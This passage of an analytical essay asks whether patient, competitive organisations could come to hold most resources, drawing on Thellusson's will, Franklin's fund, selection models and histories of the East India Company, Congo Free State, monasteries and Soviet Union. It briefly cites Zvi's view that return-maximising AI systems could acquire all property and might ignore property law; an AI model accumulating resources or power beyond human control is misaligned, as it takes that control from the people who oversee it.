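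Christiano's argument is harder to apply to organisations than to individuals. A person is usually patient because they care about something in the future. But a foundation can be patient just because its charter forbids the trustees to spend the capital. In that case, its growing wealth would not be evidence that anyone there cares about the future or has thought carefully about it.

### Thellusson's will and Franklin's loans

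Peter Thellusson, a City of London merchant, made a will of this kind in 1796. According to *The Story of Peter Thellusson*, a newspaper account from 1858, he owned land that brought in £4,500 a year and had about £600,000 in money. He died in 1797 and left most of his fortune to trustees, who were to reinvest all the income until nine of his descendants had died. The eldest male descendants of his sons would then inherit. The whole fortune was worth roughly £700,000, and at 5% a year it would have grown to about £12 million by the time the last of the nine died, in February 1856.

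The will alarmed Parliament, which passed the Accumulations Act in July 1800 to stop others from copying it. The Act allowed accumulation for at most 21 years, according to a later High Court of Australia case about another will. But the courts upheld Thellusson's own will, so his trustees went on accumulating for almost six decades. The family then went to court over which descendants were the eldest, and the House of Lords settled the dispute in June 1859. *Thellusson v Woodford* records that, after heavy expenses, the heirs received not much more than Thellusson had left in his will.

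Benjamin Franklin's plan was more modest and more successful. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at interest to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship there. After 100 years, each city could spend about three quarters of its fund on public works and had to keep lending the rest. After 200 years, each city would share what was left with its state. Franklin forecast that each fund would by then hold £4,061,000, assuming 5% interest and no losses (When and Where in Boston, *Franklin Fund is established*).

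| | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in, 1790 | £1,000 (about $4,400) | £1,000 (about $4,400) |
| Franklin's forecast for 1990 | about $18 million | about $18 million |
| Value in 1990 | about $4.5 million | about $2 million |
| Average growth a year | about 4.2% | about 3.8% |

The forecast uses the exchange rate of 1790, and the growth rates assume that each city withdrew three quarters of its fund after a century. The 1990 values come from Billy Penn, which attributes the gap between the cities to different management. The city of Philadelphia received only $520,000 of its fund, and the state of Pennsylvania took the rest. *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*, published by the Franklin Institute, credits the first payout with helping to create the institute, a science museum that received another $850,000 after the second payout.

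Boston's fund grew less than one percentage point a year more slowly than Franklin had predicted, and ended up with a quarter of the sum he expected. But the fund's share of the economy matters more than its size in dollars to the question of who ends up with most resources. America's national income in money terms grew very roughly 30,000-fold between 1790 and 1990. The fund grew about 4,000-fold, even with the withdrawal added back, so its share fell by more than four fifths. Its managers were patient, but they earned a poor return on small loans while millions of newcomers built farms, railways and factories.

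Richer and better-managed institutions have done better, but saving alone has not yet given any private organisation a large share of the world's resources. Harvard has existed since 1636, and its endowment of about $57 billion in 2025 equalled about 0.03% of American household wealth.

### Saving when machines do the work

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why saving has done little to concentrate wealth and why that could change. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that the rich save more and earn more on their savings, so inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A hammer is useful only if somebody is free to swing it, so as owners accumulate hammers, each one earns less and workers' wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has been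 a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, extra capital would stay useful however much of it there was. Capital owners' share of income would approach 100%. People who started with nothing could no longer catch up by working or, once AI systems were also the entrepreneurs, by founding companies. Wealth would go to whoever started rich, saved most and could bind their successors to keep saving.

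How they invested would also matter. Trammell and Patel expect the winners to follow something close to the *Kelly rule*, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even money, a Kelly investor stakes 20% of their wealth on heads at each toss. An investor who stakes everything each time has higher expected wealth but will probably go bankrupt within a few tosses.

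Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts that spend slowly to gain a growing share of income. American law generally requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation that earns 5% and pays out the minimum does not grow. If full automation raised returns to 30%, the same foundation would grow by almost a quarter every year despite the rule.

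Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel treat a rising capital share as if it had to reach 100%, when it might rise from 30% to 70% and stop. If labour keeps any value, its share falls to zero only when capital grows without limit. That requires the return on capital to stay above depreciation plus the return that savers demand for waiting, however much capital already exists. Scarce land or energy could push the return below that level. Rapid progress also raises depreciation, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30% of their value each year, against an older rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general.

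Albrecht's objection implies a limit to concentration, but it doesn't remove the danger. If wages stay at 30% of income, the most patient owner could in principle end up with all the capital and 70% of income, far more than the owner of all capital could get today. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* argues that wages are likely to survive because people will go on paying for human company, art and performance even when machines can supply something similar.

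In *Dos Capital*, Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but considers the premises absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that courts will respect property claims of any size, up to whole galaxies, and that humans will hold the capital. Zvi expects AI systems told to maximise returns to earn the best returns, and so to end up with all property if AI systems can own it. Stratechery also finds it odd to imagine such powerful machines still obeying the property laws of 2025.

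These doubts about property are serious for an owner like Thellusson, whose fortune depended entirely on judges and trustees, but less so for a state or a company whose own robots guard its mines. If property law fails, resources go to whoever can seize and hold them, so the outcome depends more on competition than on saving.

### Whether organisations can evolve

Competition would be most worrying if it worked like natural selection, with each generation of organisations more single-minded about growth than the one before. The *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives the size of such an effect. For a trait z,

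change in average z = cov(v, z) + E(v × Δz)

where v is an organisation's number of successors relative to the average, and Δz is the difference between the successors' trait and its own. The covariance, cov, is positive if organisations with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term, an average over all organisations, covers errors in inheritance.

Suppose each company gets a score for how strongly it pursues growth at the expense of everything else, where 0 is the level ordinary people would choose. Half the companies score 0 and half score 0.2, and those scoring 0.2 leave three times as many successors as the others. The covariance between a company's score and its number of successors relative to the average is 0.05. If successors were perfect copies, the average score would therefore rise by 0.05 in one generation, from 0.10 to 0.15.

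The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that real companies are far from perfect copies of their parent companies. Much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, and a chief executive can't divide in two when the company founds a subsidiary. If a company hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, and a gene with a 3% advantage still needs 768 generations to spread through a population. Bankruptcy does remove incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky argues that human designers account for far more of a company's structure than bankruptcy does.

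A small calculation shows how much the quality of copying matters. Let d be the average distance from the human level, let selection add 0.05 in each generation, and let new staff remove a fraction λ of the existing distance. Then

d(next) = (1 − λ) × d + 0.05

and d settles at 0.05/λ. If new staff remove half the distance in each generation, organisations stay only 0.1 above the human level, however long they compete. If new staff remove 1%, organisations end up 5 above it, which is fifty times as far. The value drift that frustrates founders therefore also protects everyone else, because it keeps pulling organisations back towards what ordinary people want. An organisation that could copy its goals exactly from one generation of AI systems to the next would lose much of this protection.

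But the larger deviation develops slowly. With a 1% loss, organisations need about 69 generations to get halfway to 5, or about 1,700 years if a generation of leaders lasts 25 years. The calculation also assumes that new and more extreme organisations keep appearing for selection to act on.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay replied that companies don't need children to pass on their traits, because they copy successful ideas from each other. Others doubted that this copying is accurate enough for evolution, since people usually understand business ideas only vaguely. Both points seem right. A practice that someone can write down, such as a monthly sales quota, spreads quite accurately, but a company's general character does not.

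Another reply to the essay is more troubling, because it doesn't depend on inheritance. Evolution needs many generations to produce something complex, but one round of selection can be enough if the dangerous type already exists. The reply drew on the economist Robin Hanson's model of space colonisation, in which settlers who turn everything they find into faster expansion come to dominate the frontier, even if they were very rare at the start. If one of a thousand equally large organisations puts all its income into expansion and grows by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 5%, it will own half of their combined resources after about 150 years. It only has to keep its character and avoid ruin for that long.

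### War and the number of states

European states are the clearest historical case of competition removing organisations. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He attributed the decline mainly to the cost of war. Cannon, fortresses and standing armies grew more expensive, so rulers needed officials who could collect taxes. Those who couldn't raise enough money lost their territory to better-funded rivals.

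Between 1500 and 1900, the number of states halved about every 93 years. At that pace, only one would have remained by about 2330, but the trend reversed. Empires broke up, and the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 in 2011. Since 1945, states have rarely disappeared through conquest. Nuclear weapons, nationalism and the rule against taking territory by force may all have contributed to this, and some of them may not last.

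War caused only part of the earlier decline. Marriages between ruling families and the treaties of the Napoleonic period also removed many small territories without a battle.

War favoured states that could tax and fight, largely regardless of what their inhabitants wanted. Yet the winners were not always worse for their people. Kings who needed money often had to bargain with those who had it, and some parliaments gained their powers this way. People benefited because rulers depended on taxpayers and soldiers, so this history offers little reassurance about a future in which rulers need neither.

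### The cost of good values in a race

In a race to expand, organisations that spend resources on something worthwhile might lose out to those that don't. If a coloniser that builds schools falls behind one that builds only ships, the second will come to control most resources. Carl Shulman disagreed in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, arguing that keeping good values would be only a slight disadvantage, even under strong competition.

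Imagine settlers who take 1,000 years to reach each new star and another 100 to build the next ships. If they pause for one extra year at each star to build schools, they expand about 0.1% more slowly. A rival that set out from the same place and expanded without pausing could eventually reach every new star first. The settlers can avoid this delay by sending instructions with their ships to build the schools after the frontier has moved on. The instructions weigh almost nothing, and many stars will shine for billions of years after the frontier has passed, so the settlers lose very little by waiting.

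This works only if the settlers still want schools when the race is over. Many generations of single-minded expansion might change their goals, unless they can copy those goals very accurately. Some values also can't be postponed. For example, if the fastest way to build ships were to use minds that suffer, an organisation that refused would be slower throughout the race, and if it gave in, it couldn't make up for the suffering afterwards.

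Shulman's argument implies that bad values can survive competition as well as good ones can. The shipping company could cross the galaxy in the fastest ships available, claim the stars before its rivals, and then go back to building freighters. Competition would force it to expand efficiently but would give it no reason to adopt better goals.

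## Historical cases: chartered companies, church estates and totalitarian states

Several organisations have held great power for a long time and faced serious charges of misusing it. The East India Company, the Congo Free State, the monasteries of medieval England and the Soviet Union differ in almost every other way, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: what goal it pursued, how much land, trade or force it controlled, whom it harmed, who tried to correct it, and what ended it.

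### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on the last day of 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half it was mostly a trading business that bought spices, cotton cloth and tea, sold them in London and paid dividends to its shareholders. It kept some soldiers to guard its warehouses and hired more in the 1740s, when it was fighting its French competitor.

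In 1757 the Company's troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India, at the battle of Plassey. The Company had first made a secret deal with one of his generals, whom it then put in his place. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and its neighbours. Until then the Company had paid for most Indian goods with silver from England. Now it could tax Bengali weavers and use the money to buy their cloth. It also used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory that it could tax. By 1803 the Company had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indians, and by the 1850s it ruled nearly the whole subcontinent, directly or through dependent princes.

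The directors in London wanted steady dividends and often opposed new wars, which were expensive. Their employees in India had low salaries and sought their own profit. Nearly everyone traded on the side, and a parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in presents that Company men had taken from Bengal's princes in the ten years after Plassey. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, so the directors often learned of a war too late to forbid it. In 1784 Parliament declared that conquest in India was against the wish and honour of the nation, but the Company's territory kept growing for another seventy years. The directors and employees were in a principal-agent conflict, but neither group was working for the people who paid the taxes.

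The rains failed in 1769, and by the following summer starving people in Bengal were eating leaves and selling their children. The Environment & Society Portal estimates that up to ten million people died, a third of the population. That fraction comes from Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772 and had no census to work from. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the toll at about 1.2 million. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* says that the famine is poorly documented and that people in India and Bangladesh remember it as the result of the East India Company's greed.

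The Company's tax records are much better than its records of deaths. The Victorian official W. W. Hunter calculated that the Company waived less than 5% of the land tax in the famine year and raised the demand by 10% the following year. Hastings reported that the Company collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the drought. He explained that officials had kept the total up by force, partly through a levy that made surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or run away.

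A drought this severe would have killed many people under any ruler. Famine had killed millions in western and central India under the Mughals in the 1630s. The Company therefore isn't to blame for every death, and nobody can say how many more people would have survived with lower taxes and more rice. But the tax figures are good evidence of the Company's goal. Revenue stayed up in a province full of abandoned fields, so the Company's officials must have worked hard to collect it in one district after another.

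Parliament stepped in when the Company ran out of money and, in 1772, asked the government for a loan of more than £1 million. In return, the Regulating Act of 1773 imposed a governor-general, a council and a supreme court in Calcutta, and limited dividends until the Company had repaid the loan. An act of 1784 added a government board to supervise the Company. The politician Edmund Burke led the impeachment of Hastings, who went on trial in 1788 and was acquitted by the House of Lords in 1795. Reform was slow partly because many members of Parliament owned Company shares or had made their fortunes in India. In 1833 Parliament made the Company stop trading. The Company still had shareholders, but its only activity was now governing India, and Indian taxpayers had to fund its guaranteed dividend of 10.5%.

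Much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857. British troops crushed the rebellion with great cruelty, and the next year Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown, 86 years after the Company's request for a loan. The Crown kept the land tax and most of the officials, and another famine killed more than five million people under its rule between 1876 and 1878. Ending the Company's rule removed its shareholders from the government of India but didn't make that government answerable to Indians.

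### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium acquired his colony by promising to fight the slave trade and to keep the Congo open to merchants of every nation. In 1885 the other European powers accepted him as the personal ruler of the territory, which he never visited and which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium.

Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, writes that the Congo Free State was short of money from the start. Its capital came mostly from the king, who wanted local taxes to pay for his imperial projects. Most Congolese had no cash to tax, so officials took ivory, food and labour instead. In 1891 the state claimed all "vacant" land, including most of the rubber forests, just as the new pneumatic tyre was driving up demand for rubber. It leased large areas to private companies in which it kept a big stake, and villagers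 had to pay their tax in rubber. By 1900 the state's deficits had become sizeable surpluses.

Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* explains how the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, worked. One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and demanded about 4 kg of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area the men spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest finding enough. The agents' pay rose with the amount of rubber they delivered. Each post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. They were usually outsiders, because the companies expected them to be more willing to use violence. If the rubber fell short, sentries flogged people, took their relatives hostage or shot them. Agents around a single post imprisoned 44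 chiefs in July 1902.

Holmström and Milgrom's model of the teacher who drills pupils for a test applies here too, with far higher stakes. The companies measured rubber but not whether villagers had time to grow food. They didn't even look after the vines, which were easy to damage, though their own future income depended on them, and by 1905 the wild rubber in the region was nearly gone.

A second, worse measure was to demand a human hand for every bullet used, because officers worried that soldiers were wasting ammunition. But a soldier could get a hand from someone he hadn't shot. One witness told investigators that sentries had cut off a woman's hands while she was still alive.

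Orders from Europe to behave better had little effect. One More Voice's *Notes on Refugee Tribes Encountered in July 1903* reproduces the notes of Roger Casement, a British consul who travelled up the river to investigate. Refugees told him they had heard that letters had come from Europe ordering good treatment, and that local officials had laughed and torn them up. Casement suspected them of exaggerating, but a few days later a letter confirmed much of what he had heard about one official. That official's successor was a gentle man whom villagers had begun to trust. A fellow officer had written telling him to talk less and shoot more, and the successor was about to leave the state's service because he could not bear to go on. A system like this can stay cruel without recruiting cruel people, because kind people may leave.

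Roes objects to histories that explain everything by Leopold's greed. Officers and sentries improvised much of the violence on the spot, often copying the methods of slave traders already in the region, and the central government was too weak to control them. Later colonial officials forced people to grow cotton with just as much coercion but without the same culture of violence. Despite this weak control, the Congo state was clearly unified enough to have a goal for revenue, which the central government set while tolerating almost any way of meeting it. In November 1903 the state limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but the administration in Brussels made clear at the same time that revenue should keep rising.

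Nobody knows how many people died. The best local evidence comes from the *Statement in Regard to the Condition of the Natives in Lake Mantumba*, which Casement attached to his report and One More Voice has published. It lists fourteen villages that together had about 12,300 people in 1893 and about 1,600 in 1903, a fall of 87%, but it puts the decline for the district at only about 60%. Some of the missing villagers were hiding in the forest and others had crossed into French territory, so the decline overstates the number of deaths. The statement also attributes the decline to hunger, disease and a falling birth rate. Some women were refusing to have children because they couldn't run from soldiers while pregnant or carrying a baby.

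Estimates for the whole country vary far more. Lowes and Montero repeat the best-known figure, ten million deaths between 1880 and 1920, or about half the population. Adam Hochschild, whose book *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) made that figure famous, defends the claim that the population halved in The American Conservative, citing a colonial commission and the historian Jan Vansina. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson, quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, thinks the population fell from between 10.5 and 15 million in 1885 to about 10 million in the 1920s, a loss of half a million to five million.

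These estimates are mostly similar for the 1920s but differ for 1885, when nobody had counted. An estimate of the loss is therefore largely a guess about the initial population. The forty years that Hochschild discusses also include twelve after Leopold's state had ended, and epidemics caused much of the death toll. In *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement, on the Administration*, Casement himself described the ravages of sleeping sickness on the lower river. Roes accepts all this but still holds the state responsible, because exhausted and hungry people die of diseases they might otherwise have survived, and the population also fell sharply in places that the major epidemics never reached.

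*The Crime of the Congo* (2023) takes up the long argument over whether what happened in the Congo was genocide. Hochschild thinks that strictly speaking it was not, since nobody set out to exterminate a people. The state needed the Congolese alive to collect rubber. He says conditions began to improve around 1920, when Belgian officials realised they would soon have no labour force left. An organisation that depends on workers has some reason to stop killing them, but in the Congo it took decades for this to have much effect.

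European traders whom the state had shut out of the rubber business were the first to complain. Missionaries and former officials then supplied evidence of atrocities, and in 1904 E. D. Morel, a former shipping clerk, founded the Congo Reform Association. Its speakers toured Britain with lantern slides of mutilated people. Leopold paid for propaganda, but a commission of inquiry that he himself had appointed heard many Congolese witnesses and confirmed much of the criticism. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908.

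This case comes closer to correction by persuasion than any other in this section. But the system the reformers opposed was already declining, since Abir and Anversoise had left in 1906 with their rubber almost exhausted. Forced collection continued after the annexation in some southern districts, where rubber remained.

### Monasteries and their land

Monasteries are a harder case, because many of the people who paid for them thought the money was well spent. In the early 1530s England had more than 800 religious houses, with about 12,000 monks, nuns, canons and friars. A royal survey of 1535 put their net income at about £136,000 a year, more than the king's ordinary revenue. Estimates of their share of English land range from under a fifth to about a third.

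Monasteries received most of their land from landowners in exchange for prayers, which the donors believed would shorten their time in purgatory. Church law made it hard for an abbot to give the land up. A noble family could lose an estate through a daughter's marriage, an heir's gambling or a failed rebellion. An abbey's land did not pass through heirs, and the monks elected a new abbot when the old one died, so an abbey could keep the same manor for five hundred years. Kings lost income when land stopped passing between heirs, and from 1279 English law restricted gifts of land to monasteries.

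The Church did lose some land. The historian David Herlihy studied thousands of charters from continental Europe and counted how often the neighbouring field belonged to a church. By this measure, the Church's share rose to about a third in the ninth century. It then fell well below that as nobles seized church property by force or leased it and never gave it back, which the rule against selling land did little to prevent.

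In return, monks lodged travellers, looked after some of the sick, taught a few boys, copied books and gave food and money to the poor. Almsgiving took only a small part of monastic income. The historian Alexander Savine calculated in 1909 that the alms in the royal survey came to about 3%, but the survey listed only those that a founder had made compulsory, and Neil Rushton later put the true figure at closer to 7%.

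They could also be hard landlords. The abbots of St Albans required townspeople to grind their corn at the abbey's mill for a fee. In the fourteenth century one abbot confiscated the townspeople's millstones and paved a floor in the abbey with them. During the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 the townspeople broke in, dug up the stones and shared out the pieces.

There is also evidence that these estates served people well. When Henry VIII began to close the monasteries in 1536, some 30,000 people in the north of England joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, a rising whose demands included restoring the abbeys. Their leader, Robert Aske, said that the abbeys had given generously to the poor. The journalist William Cobbett argued in the 1820s that monks had been easier landlords than the gentry who replaced them. Eamon Duffy's *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992) argues more broadly that ordinary people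 in England were attached to the old religion until the government took it away. The rebels had other grievances, including taxes, and the south didn't rise, but the abbeys still had popular support of a kind that Abir probably never had among Congolese villagers.

Whether people would, on reflection, have rejected the monasteries depends mostly on whether prayers help the dead. Historians can't settle that, so the monasteries are a real example of the problem illustrated earlier by the imaginary church that spends half the world's income on worship.

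The monasteries also fit the definition of an institution only individually, not as a group. They belonged to several orders, many answered to the local bishop, and no one commanded them all, which made them easy to close. In 1536 Parliament dissolved the houses with incomes under £200 a year. Royal agents then pressed the larger ones to surrender, and in 1539 the government executed the abbots of Reading, Colchester and Glastonbury, a house more than eight hundred years old. The last house surrendered in March 1540.

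Reform was hardly Henry's purpose, though his officials had collected stories of lazy and immoral monks. He founded six bishoprics and a few colleges with part of the proceeds and spent much more on wars with France and Scotland. In the last section's terms, the monasteries were patient owners whose yearly risk of ruin was very low for centuries, until a king who needed money had the law and the soldiers on his side. Their land then went to the Crown, whose goals were no closer to those of the poor.

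### The Soviet Union

By the mid-1930s the Soviet Communist Party controlled the army, the police, the courts, the newspapers, all large industry and nearly all the farmland in a country that covered a sixth of the world's land. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this regime, along with Nazi Germany and Maoist China, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He writes that its original goal was to change human nature by turning ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. People didn't want to change, so the party used terror. Over time its leaders cared less about changing human nature and more about staying in power, an example of the goal displacement that Michels described in the German socialists.

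Caplan cites an estimate that the Soviet state killed about 20 million civilians. Many historians who have worked in the archives give lower totals, which depend largely on how they count famine deaths. The secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone.

The party stopped people from correcting its mistakes mainly by owning everything. Anyone who wanted to oppose it needed a job, a flat and a printing press, and could get them only from the state. Suppressing criticism also cut the leaders off from bad news. In January 1937 census takers counted 162 million people, several million fewer than Stalin had led the public to expect, largely because so many had died in the famine of 1932–33. The government suppressed the results and arrested the officials responsible. Caplan gives the example of Stalin refusing in 1941 to believe repeated warnings that Hitler was about to invade.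 Caplan adds that totalitarian regimes can still be very good at tasks that need only brute force and resources, as the speed of the Soviet atomic bomb project showed.

Caplan thinks the Soviet system collapsed because it failed to solve the problem of *succession*, which is making sure that each generation of leaders is as committed as the last. He doesn't think poor results caused the collapse, because Soviet rule was most secure when its results were worst. Stalin stayed in power through a famine that killed millions, whereas the reforms of the 1980s began when conditions were comparatively good.

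Stalin died in 1953. His eventual successor, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the basic structure of the Soviet system but killed far fewer people and released most of the prisoners in the labour camps. He also told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised believers at home and abroad. The men who removed him in 1964 stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes but did not bring back mass terror, and they found that jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the country quiet. By 1985 few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left. The party leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, to lead the country, and his moderate reforms got out of control. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

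Caplan argues that successive leaders softened because they compared their countries with freer ones. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to notice because they travelled the most. A regime can prevent such comparisons by sealing its borders, as Albania and North Korea did. But a sealed country can't borrow new ideas, so it slowly falls behind its rivals until one of them is strong enough to overthrow the regime. Caplan calls this trade-off the totalitarian dilemma.

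In a blog post (Econlib, 2009), he goes further and argues that with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, Soviet communism could have lasted forever. The sociologist Randall Collins would have disagreed. According to the blogger Welsh, Collins predicted the Soviet collapse from geography and resources. The Soviet Union had hostile neighbours on several sides, especially after it fell out with China, and less wealth than the rival alliance.

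North Korea's history supports Caplan's argument. The country is much poorer than the Soviet Union was and has a far richer rival next door, yet its rulers stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and they kept the succession within one family. The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is evidence against it. Hardliners in Moscow tried to reverse course and were defeated within three days, so by then, at least, something besides good intentions at the top was keeping the party from returning to the old system.

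The two explanations also overlap. Gorbachev's colleagues chose a younger man partly because they could see the country falling behind, so the pressures Collins describes influenced the decisions of the people Caplan describes. Caplan admits that the evidence is thin, because the whole Soviet bloc fell together and counts as roughly one observation.

If Caplan is right, a worldwide totalitarian state would be much more durable than any regime so far, because its officials would have no foreign countries to compare it with or keep up with. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* classes such a state, if it lasted, as one of Ord's unrecoverable dystopias. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that one emerges within the next thousand years and then lasts at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one.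 These numbers imply at most about a 20% chance that the world unites under one government. Caplan calls them guesswork, and the useful part is that he thinks the risk is 250 times higher if the world unites than if the number of countries never falls.

### A sample of notorious organisations

Power can go uncorrected for a long time even when it has many well-informed critics. But none of these organisations came close to holding most of the world's resources. The shares below are rough. They count the people under an organisation's rule or, for the monasteries, everyone in the country where they owned land.

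| | Years in power | Largest share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company, as a government | 1765–1858 | about 17% |
| Congo Free State | 1885–1908 | about 1% |
| English monasteries | more than 800 years | under 1% |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | about 8% |

Parliament could abolish the Company's rule by passing a law, and Henry VIII could abolish the monasteries the same way. Leopold's colony depended on the tolerance of stronger European states. The Soviet leaders had no superior, but they had rich neighbours, and their successors could change course. A dominant institution would have no superior and no rival, so the only check certain to remain would be the possibility that its own leaders change course.

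These four cases were chosen because they are infamous, so they can't be used to estimate how often organisations go wrong. They will make large organisations look more dangerous than they usually are. Thousands of other organisations never became notorious. The Muscovy Company, for instance, received its English charter in 1555 and traded with Russia for centuries without conquering anyone.

The list is also biased in the reassuring direction, because all four organisations have lost the power that made them notable. The ruling parties of North Korea and China took power in 1948 and 1949 and have governed for longer than the Soviet Communist Party did, although China's gave up most of Mao's methods after his death. Leaving out surviving regimes makes failure look inevitable. Nor could any list of past cases include an organisation that ruled the whole world permanently, because it would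 still be in power.

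## How long institutions last and how long their effects persist

The last section described notorious organisations rather than typical ones, but researchers have also measured the lifetimes of thousands of companies and hundreds of states. Other researchers, all economists, have looked for damage that organisations left behind, sometimes centuries after they had gone.

### Companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied 26,561 companies that reported sales on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It dated a company's birth to its first sales report and its death to the year the reports stopped. In a typical cohort, half the companies had died after about ten years. The estimates ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending mainly on how each method treated the nearly 7,000 companies still alive in 2009.

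More surprisingly, age made little difference. A company that had been on the market for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one that had been there for ten. The yearly chance that a surviving organisation comes to an end is its *hazard rate*. If the hazard rate h is constant, the fraction of organisations that survive for t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

and the *half-life* is the time it takes for this fraction to fall to one half. With a half-life of ten years, a century contains ten halvings, so about 1 company in 1,000 survives it.

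| Yearly hazard | Half-life | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.34% | about 200 years | 71% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |

Small errors in the hazard rate cause large errors in estimates of long-term survival. Daepp and colleagues put a company's chance of surviving a century at about 4.5 in 100,000, using a hazard rate that implies a half-life of seven years. With a half-life of ten years, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000, roughly twenty times higher.

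British figures are similar. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, 19 of 1,513 British companies survived the 70 years from 1948. With a half-life of ten years, about 12 would have survived.

The formula is much less accurate for very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies with the hazard rate they used, about 4,500 would last 100 years and none would last 200. Japan alone has more than 30,000 companies over a century old. The Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi traced its founding to 578 and stayed independent until 2006, when it went into liquidation and another construction company bought its assets.

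One likely reason is that some organisations are much sturdier than others. Suppose half of a group have a yearly hazard of 1% and the other half 0.1%. The average is 0.55%, and if every organisation had that hazard, about 1 in 250 would survive for 1,000 years. In the mixed group about 18% survive, nearly all of them from the sturdy half. The risk of a misaligned institution lasting for a very long time therefore depends mainly on the hazard of the sturdiest organisations, and the average company's half-life is almost no help in estimating that.

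The word "death" is also misleading, because mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had once controlled most American oil refining. Two of its successors became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999. By this count Mobil died that year, although its wells kept producing oil for the new owner.

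An acquisition usually ends the old board's control, so it is evidence that companies lose the power to pursue their own goals. But it also leaves property in fewer hands. If companies disappeared only through takeovers, they could keep disappearing at the usual rate until one company owned everything.

### States and empires

States last much longer than companies. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. An empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age.

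In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, and a constant hazard of about 0.34% a year fitted the data well. At that rate, about six of the 168 should have lasted a thousand years, and about five did. Two of these, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India, lasted around 2,000 years, longer than a constant hazard would lead us to expect for any of the 168.

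A larger study found a different pattern in the early years. Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues analysed 324 pre-modern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). An article on the website Resilience quotes the team as finding the same pattern in both of the databases they used. In humans, by comparison, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years throughout life.

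Ciliberti's sample was four times as large as Arbesman's, which may have been too small to reveal ageing, but it also showed no clear departure from a constant hazard, though he notes that this doesn't prove the hazard was constant. The results also depend on how empires and states are defined. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one, so his lifetimes partly reflect how historians customarily divide empires. Kemp, in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, had to define a state before he could date the end of any.

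This dispute matters less for the long-term question than it seems to, because it concerns the first two centuries of a state's existence. Neither side found that states become safer with age. On these figures, a state that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to last another thousand than a state that has lasted three hundred.

Ciliberti also measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to a maximum size and stayed there until they collapsed. Longer-lived empires shrank somewhat before collapsing, but were still close to their average size at the end. He suspects that invasions, climate crises and other rare external shocks ended most of them. A dominant institution would still face droughts and volcanic eruptions but not invasions, so its hazard rate could be well below any in these samples.

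### Old organisations with new purposes

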